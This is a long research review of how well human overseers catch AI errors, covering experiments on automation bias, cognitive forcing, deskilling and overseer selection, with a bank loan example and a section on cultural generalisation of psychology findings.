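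The participants who scored 61.8% saw only the model's overall verdict. Those who scored 66.9% also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical details, with an explanation for each. The group with the fuller display scored higher because it overturned fewer of the model's right answers, 22.6% compared with 32.2%. It also caught fewer of the model's errors, 35.4% compared with 43.8%. Its members agreed with the model more often whether it was right or wrong, which raised their scores because the model was usually right. The difference in catch rates across the displays was too small to be statistically reliable, so the safest conclusion is that the fuller display did not help people find errors.

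The participants had some experience buying or evaluating used cars, but none was a dealer. They all received advice, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have done without it. The disappointing result is not unusual, though. Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments, which found that people working with an AI performed worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone.

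Fact-checkers showed a similar pattern in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). The kinds of AI assistance that helped them most when the AI was right also harmed them most when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not improve. The exception was a display that showed them the evidence the AI had found but not its verdict, which raised their accuracy where the verdict was right and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong. This may be because the AI could find useful evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that researchers should report people's responses to right and wrong outputs separately.

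### Wrong advice in cockpits and clinics

Researchers who study automation bias usually give people some wrong advice on purpose. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s, in research on automated cockpits. They were concerned that crews would rely on the automation instead of looking for information themselves. The distinction between errors of commission and errors of omission comes from the same line of research.

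Medical researchers later took up the idea. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of studies on tasks such as reading electrocardiograms. In that analysis, wrong advice from a decision-support system made a wrong clinical judgment 26% more likely.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), the much-cited study by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues on the EDPS's list, found a far larger effect. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated them on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. The radiologists believed that an AI was suggesting a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next forty were wrong.

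| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a test using only correct suggestions would have shown little difference between them. At these rates, the very experienced readers would be right on about 71% of the last forty images and the inexperienced readers on about 62%. The suggestions themselves were right on 70%.

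These figures don't show how often AI causes radiologists to make mistakes. As the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging pointed out, the experiment didn't compare them with radiologists reading the same images unaided. Some of the twelve images may have been so difficult that the radiologists would have misread them anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, not how they work with a product in use. The experiment is still good evidence that experienced professionals can follow wrong advice, but weaker evidence of how often they do.

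Another mammography study looked at errors of omission. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median share of cancers that radiologists detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. The radiologists also made fewer and shorter visual fixations in those cases, which fits the view of automation bias as misplaced attention.

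### What 2,784 people missed in emissions tables

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a much larger experiment as evidence on automation bias. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, basing the errors on ones that language models had made on the same task. Each participant checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, in which four of the suggested figures were wrong and three were right.

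Catch rates depended heavily on the kind of error. Participants caught 82% of figures with typos, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors they could see only by applying the definitions in the instructions. The carpenter's outdated income figure resembles the wrong-year errors, if the officer's screen shows both years. A mistake in how the system treats irregular income from self-employment would be more like the errors of definition. If a bank reported a single catch rate for both, it would not show how well its officers catch either kind.

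Lack of knowledge also led participants to override correct suggestions. To recognise that one suggestion was correct, they had to know two different ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% accepted it.

The researchers also tested whether extra work discourages people from correcting an AI. Half the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the others also had to enter the right value. Those with the extra work rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also overturned fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for participants' characteristics. Beck and colleagues present this behaviour as a harmful shortcut, which is true of the missed errors, but the extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to override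 in general. If a bank's system is rarely wrong, making overrides slightly more work could reduce the total number of errors while leaving more of the wrongly refused applicants without a loan.

Among the 1,230 participants who had answered questions about AI and automation a week earlier, those more sceptical of AI caught more errors but also overturned more correct figures. They were more accurate overall, but that result depends on the test's error rate. Four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, so the break-even catch rate was only three quarters of the detrimental override rate. If scepticism raised the catch rate by ten percentage points and the detrimental override rate by five, accuracy in the emissions test would clearly improve. In the example with 10,000 cases and a 5% error rate, the same changes would fix 50 more errors and add 475.

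It made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants also made no difference, though it may have been too small or too hard to win to motivate anyone. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so they could not tell how many errors participants would have made by themselves.

### Pathologists who changed their minds

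Comparing the same people with and without AI avoids that problem. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again with predictions from a working AI. One kind of DNA sequencing requires a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it correctly placed the image above or below that threshold.

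In 67 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, the experts moved to the AI's side of the threshold. They went from wrong to right 29 times and from right to wrong 38 times, a net loss of nine correct answers. Yet the estimates became more accurate on average. Without time pressure, their mean distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7.

Both results can be true because an estimate can move closer to the true figure and still cross to the wrong side of a threshold. Suppose the true figure is 27%. An expert who first estimates 45% is 18 points off but correctly concludes that the sample has enough tumour cells. If a prediction of 20% leads the expert to settle on 24%, the new estimate is only three points off, but the expert now wrongly concludes that the sample has too few. Loan officers face the same problem when a cut-off score decides who gets a loan. A bank that measured only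 how close its officers' risk estimates were could miss a rise in wrong decisions.

Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is the 38 harmful switches divided by all 560 estimates. Earlier medical studies that counted the same way found 6% to 11%. These rates aren't directly comparable with the much higher failure rates in the mammography experiment, which cover only cases in which the suggestion was wrong. The 560 pathology estimates also include cases in which no harmful switch was possible, because the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start.

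The experts made half of their estimates against a ten-second countdown. They switched from right to wrong 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. But these wrong estimates were on average 27.8 points from the truth under time pressure, compared with 19.4 points without it. With so few switches, the difference is only suggestive. The study also had no group that repeated the task without AI. Estimates of tumour cells vary considerably, so the experts may have made some of the 67 switches anyway.

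### Graders who thought they were checking an AI

The experiments so far compare right advice with wrong advice, or work with and without AI. Another approach keeps the advice the same and changes only who seems to have given it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026, *PNAS Nexus*) reports an experiment of this kind with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a suggested grade of five out of ten, and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. Either four answers were correct, so the student deserved an eight, or only one was, so the student deserved a two. Some teachers read that a colleague had suggested the grade, and others that an AI had. The teachers then gave their own grades.

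When the suggestion was too harsh, the teachers' grades ended up about 1.4 points from the fair grade if they believed it came from a colleague, and about 1.6 points if they believed it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the gap at 0.3 points, or 22%. When the suggestion was too generous, the supposed source made no reliable difference, with grades ending up about 1.9 points from the fair grade for a colleague's suggestion and 1.8 for an AI's. The teachers therefore corrected generous grades less well than harsh ones regardless of the supposed source, but they deferred more to the AI only when the suggested grade was too harsh.

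The cause of this effect is less certain. Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of it to teachers seeing the harsh AI as competent. But the teachers answered questions about competence after grading, and on average they rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because they thought it was better.

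The effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or were confident with technology, although some of these differences were uncertain. Every suggested grade was wrong, so the results show how far teachers correct errors but not how often they would change a correct grade to a wrong one. The task was also easier than real marking because the list of correct answers made the fair grade almost obvious, yet many teachers still did not fully correct the suggested grade.

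### Selective adherence

Overseers may accept a machine's advice when it fits what they already believe and question the rest, rather than follow it regardless of its content. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this selective adherence and tested it in experiments on public sector decisions.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert, and found no sign that participants deferred more to the algorithm. In a second experiment, they also varied the teacher's ethnic background. The source of the prediction again made no significant difference, but participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority.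 This pattern did not appear in a third experiment, with Dutch civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, had made the civil servants more alert to bias.

Dutch police officers were selective in a different way in an experiment with a mock crime-prediction system, described in *‘Just like I thought’*. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations did not increase their trust. Officers who hold on to their own judgment can correct a faulty system, but they can also ignore a fair one that contradicts a prejudice. It is also hard to tell how much officers rely on advice they already agreed with. To measure the influence of advice, researchers need to know what people would have decided without it.

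### The European Commission's discrimination study

The European Commission's research centre made such a comparison in an experiment covering two fields where the AI Act requires human oversight. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and then decided how much to return to someone who had lent them money. The researchers used the results to train AI models to predict which applicants would perform well. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, while the "generic" models used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat.

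The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals in the two countries to choose one applicant from each of twelve pairs. The HR professionals chose whom to hire for the adding task, and the bankers chose whom to lend to. Their pay depended partly on how a chosen applicant had performed. About a third worked without AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

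The warning did not make the professionals more cautious. They were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and did so 55% of the time in both cases, according to a conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues. Choosing between the two applicants at random would have matched the AI's choice half the time. Most of the professionals would have earned more by always following the AI.

Even this weak influence changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women over otherwise similar men. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants, while the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias. Professionals in each country tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

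Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals were averse to algorithms and did not show automation bias. They also write that the professionals overrode the fair AI to favour the applicants they preferred, and followed the generic AI more often when its recommendations matched their preferences. Their own analysis only partly supports this. Before the choices began, the professionals stated which kinds of applicant they preferred. These preferences did predict their choices, but about as well without AI as with either version, so there is little sign that the AI made the preferences more influential.

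In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that individual overseers cannot prevent discrimination alone. It recommends continuously monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and giving decision-makers data about their own possible biases.

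### Why the findings seem to conflict

The mammography experiment is a standard example of automation bias, but Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no such bias in their study. The findings differ partly because of how automation bias is defined. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people follow an algorithm more than a human expert who gives the same advice. People who defer too much to both equally would show no automation bias by that measure. The mammography experiment had no human adviser, so it doesn't show whether radiologists would have followed a colleague's wrong suggestions just as readily. The distinction doesn't matter to the carpenter, because the refusal is just as wrong if the officer would also have deferred to a colleague. But it matters to the bank if it is considering replacing the scoring system with a human adviser to reduce the problem.

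The studies also differ in their participants and tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks from their own work. Many of the nine used online workers, who had little stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. These differences in participants and tasks may explain some of the difference in results, but they don't explain the mammography results, which came from radiologists reading mammograms.

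Automation bias and algorithm aversion can also occur together. The people who judged used cars missed 61% of the model's errors and rejected 28% of its right answers, so they relied on it both too much and too little in the same sitting. A warning against overtrust might lead people to catch more errors but also to reject more right answers. Both rates would fall only if people got better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, and some researchers hope that cognitive forcing can help them do so.

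Overseers' errors are harder to count in the Commission's study because people can disagree about which decisions were right. The generic AI predicted better than the fair AI. In lending, it correctly predicted outcomes for 91.7% of applicants, compared with 84.5% for the fair AI, though the researchers did not test either on a separate set of people. Suppose an HR manager overrides the generic AI and hires a woman who then adds up fewer numbers than the man it recommended. Judged by task performance, the override was detrimental. But if the AI preferred the man because of his gender, the same override corrected discrimination. Before counting its overseers' errors, an employer has to decide whether to judge their decisions by task performance or by whether they prevent discrimination.

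## Choosing and preparing the overseers

Once a bank knows how many errors its loan officers catch and how many they introduce, it can ask whether other people would do better. Employers tend to look for experience in the subject, some knowledge of AI and careful thinking. The evidence is strongest for experience, although a job title is a poor guide to who has it.

### Subject expertise

In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. By their standard, effective praise is specific and credits effort instead of talent. Everyone completed a short training module, then judged 20 examples without AI and 20 in each of four versions with advice from GPT-4. The researchers chose the examples so that the AI was right about 80% of them. The table compares the version without AI with the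 one that showed only the AI's verdict.

| Share of examples misjudged | Trained tutors | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, verdict hidden | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| AI wrong, verdict shown | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| AI right, verdict hidden | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| AI right, verdict shown | 20.6% | 13.4% |

The AI's wrong verdicts misled the tutors less than they misled the online workers, but its correct verdicts also helped the tutors less. Because the AI was usually right, the tutors did worse overall, scoring 71.2% across all five versions to the online workers' 74.7%. Someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 80%.

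The tutors disagreed with the AI more often than the online workers did, but no more accurately. When the tutors rejected a verdict, they were right to do so about 29% of the time, compared with about 31% for the online workers. At these rates, the tutors would do better than the online workers only if the AI were wrong in more than about 43% of cases.

Without AI, too, the tutors did no better than the online workers, scoring 69.6% compared with 71.4%. The tutors' average age was 22. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about people who are better at a task, but it shows that an employer can hire trained staff and get no advantage at the job it wants done.

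Experience helped more in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections that gave primary care doctors and medical students advice that was right 86% of the time. The most experienced doctors were the most accurate. The students, followed by the least experienced doctors, were the most likely to follow wrong advice and to keep a wrong diagnosis when the AI had the right one. So the experienced doctors were better at judging which advice to take, not simply more reluctant to take any.

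Automation bias seems to depend on the task as well as the person. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* covers the four studies that found no automation bias among experts at their own work, and three that found it among experts on realistic tasks, though with much weaker evidence. Two more found it when people with domain expertise, such as medical students, labelled medical articles by topic, which wasn't part of their work. The evidence is thin because only twelve of the 41 papers in the survey tested the experts the system was meant for.

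Experience does not fully protect overseers from an AI's mistakes. In the mammography study, even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. Experienced people may also need the AI's help. According to *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of collapsed lungs on X-rays, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases when they had AI. The same article draws on other studies to argue that junior doctors benefit the most from a correct alert and can be harmed the most by a wrong one. A bank with a reliable system might therefore find that its newest officers improve the most on ordinary files but perform the worst when the system fails.

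### Knowledge of AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this criterion. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They practised five times with feedback and no time limit, and got an average of 2.65 right, barely better than guessing. They then identified ten more aircraft with some or all of the features hidden, and had seven or ten seconds for each.

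After most of these answers, participants received a recommendation and could change them. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the recommendation was right. In the remaining rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

Horowitz and Kahn also gave each participant a score for background in AI. Familiarity (having heard or read about AI) and experience (having programmed or used AI applications) each made up two fifths of the score. Knowledge, tested with two quiz questions, made up only one fifth because the questions were so hard that just 25 people got both fully right. Using a statistical model, they estimated that people with no background in AI had a 20% chance of switching their answer after advice from an AI. The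 chance rose to 25% as background increased, then fell to 16% at the top of the scale.

They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. In their view, complete beginners distrust AI, people with some background think they understand it, and people with a lot of background know its limits.

The last part of the curve is less certain than the rest. Horowitz and Kahn's reported coefficients give 16% only at a background score of 1, and nobody scored above 0.86. At 0.86, the curve gives a little under 20%, about the same as for people with no background. The position of the peak is also unclear. In the raw averages, switching was most common near the average score of about 0.22, but the fitted curve peaks at about 0.42, higher than at least three quarters of the participants scored.

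Switching was an error only when the AI's advice was wrong, since a participant who switched after right advice corrected a mistake. If right and wrong advice were equally common, the AI contradicted about half of all first answers, so someone who switched 25% of the time may have given in to about half of the contradictions. That could be sensible for a person who was guessing anyway. The share of switches that were corrections is a better measure. Among participants who had done badly in practice, this share rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. More background seems to have helped weaker participants choose when to switch, even though it did not steadily make them switch less.

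A one-hour awareness course could move a bank's officers from no background to a little, the level at which people switched more. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already had different backgrounds, and who probably differed in other ways too, rather than teaching anyone. The participants were also members of the public identifying aircraft, not professionals doing their own work. The result therefore doesn't show that short courses backfire, but it is a good reason to test a course before relying on it.

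More thorough training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All the physicians had trained in using AI, and they could choose whether to consult the language model. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, mean diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% among those who got error-free advice and 73.3% among those whose advice contained planted errors in three of the six cases. If the errors affected only those three cases, accuracy on them was about 23 percentage points lower.

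AI-Rx concludes that automation bias "isn't an education problem". The trial can't show this, because it had no comparison group of untrained physicians, who might have done even worse.

The most promising kind of course seems to be one in which officers practise on mistakes their own system makes, but none of these studies tested it. The people who checked emissions figures missed most of the errors that they could spot only by applying the definitions, which a general talk about AI would not have taught them. Similarly, working through ten files in which the system misjudged irregular income teaches an officer something more useful than the general fact that AI can be wrong.

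### Habits of thought

Psychologists attribute much over-reliance on AI to people using fast, automatic thinking instead of slow, deliberate thinking. Checking every recommendation takes effort, so people decide whether to follow the AI based on a general impression of how good it is. Cognitive forcing is meant to interrupt this habit. Doctors already use versions of it, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

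*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three forms of cognitive forcing, which is meant to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants saw a picture of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements. In a quarter of the pictures, it missed the main source of carbohydrates, a mistake participants could find by comparing the list with the picture.

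Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. With cognitive forcing, they had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. When the suggestion was wrong, people who saw it immediately chose the right ingredient to remove only 8% of the time. Cognitive forcing raised this to 27%, with no significant difference between the three forms. People without the AI chose correctly 49% of the time, so cognitive forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

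Over all the pictures, cognitive forcing made almost no difference. Participants chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. Those with cognitive forcing caught more errors, but these averages imply that they did slightly worse when the suggestion was right, at about 67% compared with 72%. The same trade-off appeared in several of the experiments on displays and warnings. Participants also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. Communications of the ACM quotes a researcher who expects professionals in medicine and law to accept such obstacles more readily than consumers do.

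Buçinca and colleagues used four questions to measure need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and concluded that cognitive forcing helped people high in it more. That conclusion depends on which answers count as successes. When the suggestion was wrong, the rate of fully correct answers, which had to include the best replacement, rose from 2% to 11% among people high in need for cognition and from 3% to 6% among the others, a difference too small to be reliable. The rate of choosing the right ingredient to remove rose from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second. The groups therefore improved almost equally at noticing the error but differed in how well they corrected it.

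People high in need for cognition did better with or without cognitive forcing, so an employer might want to select for it. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* also found that they benefited more in two later experiments with partial explanations. A questionnaire is a poor way to select them, though, because applicants can easily guess how an employer wants them to respond to "I enjoy thinking hard". A test using sample files with planted errors would be harder to fake and closer to the work.

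Confidence is also a poor criterion for choosing overseers. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. They tended to be more confident when using the AI, but their confidence did not depend on whether the AI was right.

### The heart-sound trial

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial of cognitive forcing on 48 people with medical training. The researchers call the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. The participants were asked to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They were told that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the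 next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The others classified it themselves first and could then revise their answer. Schlicker and colleagues expected this second group to notice the failing system sooner and override it more often.

Classifying the sound first did not protect people from a broken machine's errors. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten cases to 58% in the last ten, where every recommendation was wrong and rejecting them all would have scored 100%. In those last cases, the people who had classified the sound first scored 52%, compared with 65% for the others. Their first answers had not become less accurate over the trial, but they abandoned correct ones because the machine disagreed.

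Only six of the 48 participants said afterwards that they had noticed the system getting worse. When asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said its reliability had fallen. Participants' confidence in their own diagnoses fell faster than their trust in the AI, which suggests that they blamed themselves for the disagreements. The advertised 96% may have encouraged this.

The trial was small, and the accuracy of real systems seldom falls from 90% to zero within 40 cases. In the last ten cases, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, so they can't tell how much of the result came from the wrong advice and how much from the mismatch. The trial found no effect of clinical experience, but it included so few experienced doctors that it could have missed an effect.

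The meal experiment and the heart-sound trial are less contradictory than they look. In both, people who had to think first still did worse on the AI's errors than people without AI. But the meal experiment gave participants a list they could check against the picture, while the heart-sound AI gave only a verdict, so participants who disagreed with it could only listen to the same recording again. Cognitive forcing may work only where overseers have something to compare the output with, although neither study tested this.

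Recording the first answer can also reveal a failing AI system when the overseer notices nothing wrong. Suppose doctors working alone are right three quarters of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. They would disagree with a 90% accurate system in 30% of cases, and with one that was always wrong in 75%. A hospital that kept the first answers could see that rise within days, even if each doctor blamed the disagreements on their own mistakes. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers, using tools that monitor results across many patients, are better placed than a busy doctor to detect such failures.

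### Skills that fade

An overseer who meets every criterion at hiring may not meet them two years later because of deskilling, the gradual loss of a skill through relying on a machine to do the task. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) links deskilling to a finding from memory research that people retain information better when they produce it themselves than when they read it.

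The best-known evidence comes from a study of 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, some before and some after their clinics introduced it for other procedures. eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* reports that the detection rate fell by about six percentage points. This is different from automation bias, because the doctors had no AI to follow in these procedures.

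The study did not assign doctors to AI at random, and the total number of procedures rose over the same period, so tiredness may explain part of the fall. One observational study in one speciality isn't enough to predict how fast a loan officer would lose the ability to read a set of accounts. But the evidence is strong enough to make the risk worth measuring. *AI in medicine* (2026), a review of the evidence on physicians, warns that people in training may also get less hands-on practice and so never acquire the skill their older colleagues are losing. It recommends monitoring competence and training people both with and without AI.

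The bank could do this by giving each officer a few files a week with no score attached and comparing the results over time. This is somewhat less efficient, but it gives the bank an up-to-date measure of what its officers can do alone, which it needs anyway if it expects them to take over when the system breaks down.

### Overseers who know less than the system

In some fields, the best available expert is now less accurate than the AI. *TheoPhysEval* (Raju, 2026) describes a test of 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of under $3.

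Astra's score was lower at first. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes a comment in which Raju recalls that the first marking put it in the high eighties. When the team looked into the apparent mistakes, Astra defended its answers and rejected the experts' as wrong. The experts checked again and, in several cases, found subtle errors deep in their own calculations. The first marking had counted six or seven of Astra's answers as wrong, so, given its final score, five or six of those must have been right.

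*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on a larger scale, from an audit of six older tests by physicists. The physicists checked whether each question was well posed and its official answer correct before asking whether the model had made a mistake. On the three tests drawn from public sources, they examined 152 apparent errors and attributed four to the model. The rest came from faulty questions, official answers or marking. One automated marker gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the official answer was written as √6P/18, which is equal to it.

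On those three tests, the physicists audited only questions on which every attempt by one model had been marked wrong. This method can find correct answers that were marked wrong, but it misses incorrect answers that were marked right. Raju's team also began with the disagreements, so it would have had no reason to check a question on which an expert and the AI had made the same mistake. An employer that reviews only its overseers' overrides would also miss the mistakes they share with the AI, which is another reason to audit a sample of agreements.

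Expertise was still useful in both cases. It took physicists to find the errors in the physicists' solutions, but they found them by rechecking their work after a disagreement. If the experts' first verdict had been final, most of the overrides would have made things worse.

This suggests a test for when expertise stops being enough to qualify an overseer. When a decision has two possible answers and both kinds of error are equally harmful, overrides help only if more than half of the rejected outputs were wrong. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, only 41% of the overseers' rejections were right. About 29% of the tutors' rejections were right. An expert whose rejections are right less than half the time can still be useful if disagreement leads to a second look instead of reversing the decision.

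Doctors may face this soon. According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, Emanuel and colleagues argued in *JAMA* in August 2026 that AI alone will probably provide better care than doctors alone or doctors in control of AI at five basic cognitive tasks. This is a forecast about average quality of care, and a system that is better on average can still fail badly for a particular group of patients.

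People who could not have produced an answer can still check it in several ways.

| Check | What the overseer needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the inputs with the facts | Current documents | Errors in how the system uses correct inputs |
| Ask which step is in dispute and check that step | Enough skill to follow one step | Mistakes the overseer and the AI share |
| Run a program that verifies every step | Confirmation that the formal statement means what people intended | Questions nobody can state formally |
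| Mix in cases with known answers | A supply of such cases | Failures on new kinds of case |
| Compare decisions with later outcomes | Time and good records | Harm in the meantime, and outcomes nobody can observe |

Automated verification is most advanced in mathematics. Faisal (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra Proves a 20-Year-Old Maths Theorem in 94 Minutes*, reports that the model wrote a proof of a 2006 theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The model used its own approach after the published one hit a dead end. A reader doesn't need to be a better mathematician than the model to trust such a proof, but someone must still confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one people meant to prove.

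Loan decisions have no equivalent of Lean, and neither does most of physics. Sous, one of the auditors' co-authors, thinks the hardest part of physics is usually deciding which calculations matter (*Is Physics Dead?*, 2026). A loan officer may be much worse than the scoring system at predicting who will default, and would do harm by overruling it on a hunch. But the officer can still help the carpenter by checking this year's accounts and noticing that the system used last year's.

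## Checking how far findings about Western people generalise

Many of the experiments on overseers, including those with used cars, school grades and emissions figures, took place in Europe or the United States. If the bank opens an office in Jakarta, it has to decide how much of this evidence applies to the officers it hires there. Psychologists have been arguing since 2010 over how far findings about Western people apply to people elsewhere.

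### Who takes part in psychology experiments

Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) introduced the label WEIRD in *The weirdest people in the world?*. They cite an analysis of leading journals in six branches of psychology, in which 96% of the people studied came from Western industrialised countries, home to 12% of the world's population, and 68% came from the United States alone. In the main journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses.

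A narrow sample does no harm if people everywhere are alike in what the experiment measures. To check whether they are, Henrich and his co-authors collected experiments that researchers had run in several societies. In one, people from 16 societies looked at the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. The researchers measured how much longer the shorter-looking line had to be before people judged the two equal. American undergraduates needed it to be about a fifth longer, while San foragers in the Kalahari did not experience the illusion. One explanation is that people who grow up among square-cornered buildings develop habits of seeing that produce the illusion.

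Another comparison used the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a stranger part of a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the stranger rejects the offer. In industrialised societies, players typically offer 40% to 50%, and strangers often reject offers below about 30%. When researchers ran the game in 23 small-scale societies, people in some of them made low offers and the strangers accepted. This counts against the universal sense of fairness that some other researchers had inferred from the results in industrialised societies. In a version where the stranger cannot refuse, Americans gave almost twice as much as the Hadza of Tanzania or the Tsimane of Bolivia.

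Henrich and colleagues concluded that WEIRD people are among the least representative populations from which to generalise about humans. They also acknowledged similarities between very different societies, whose people recognise the same basic facial expressions, for example, and have a similar ability to estimate quantities without counting. They took no position on whether the differences came from culture, environment or genes. They objected that researchers who study only one population cannot tell which of their findings are universal.

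The review could cover only topics on which someone had already compared societies, and researchers may be more likely to make such comparisons when they expect a difference. The review is strong evidence that even basic findings can fail to generalise, but it does not show how often they do.

### Conformity, obedience and attention to context

A loan officer may hesitate to object to an AI system's refusals when colleagues all accept them. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch studied this kind of pressure by asking people which of three lines matched a fourth, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 experiments of this type from 17 countries. On average, participants went along with the group on 29% of the trials in which it was wrong.

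Conformity was higher in collectivist countries, where people tend to put the goals of their family or work group before their own, than in individualist ones, where they tend to do the reverse. Bond and Smith found this difference with all three of the values surveys they used. But the evidence from outside the United States is thin. Americans took part in 97 of the 133 experiments, and ten of the 17 countries contributed only one experiment each. The cultural measures and features of the experiments, such as group size, together accounted for at most about a quarter of the variation in results.

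Conformity may also depend on who is in the group. One study in Japan, a country often called collectivist, found less conformity than in the United States when the others were strangers. Another found that Japanese participants conformed much more to friends than to strangers. An officer who would not contradict close colleagues might therefore still contradict a distant head office. Power distance did not predict conformity, and Bond and Smith had not expected it to. The other people in these experiments were usually fellow students, so the results are weak evidence of how an officer would respond to a manager.

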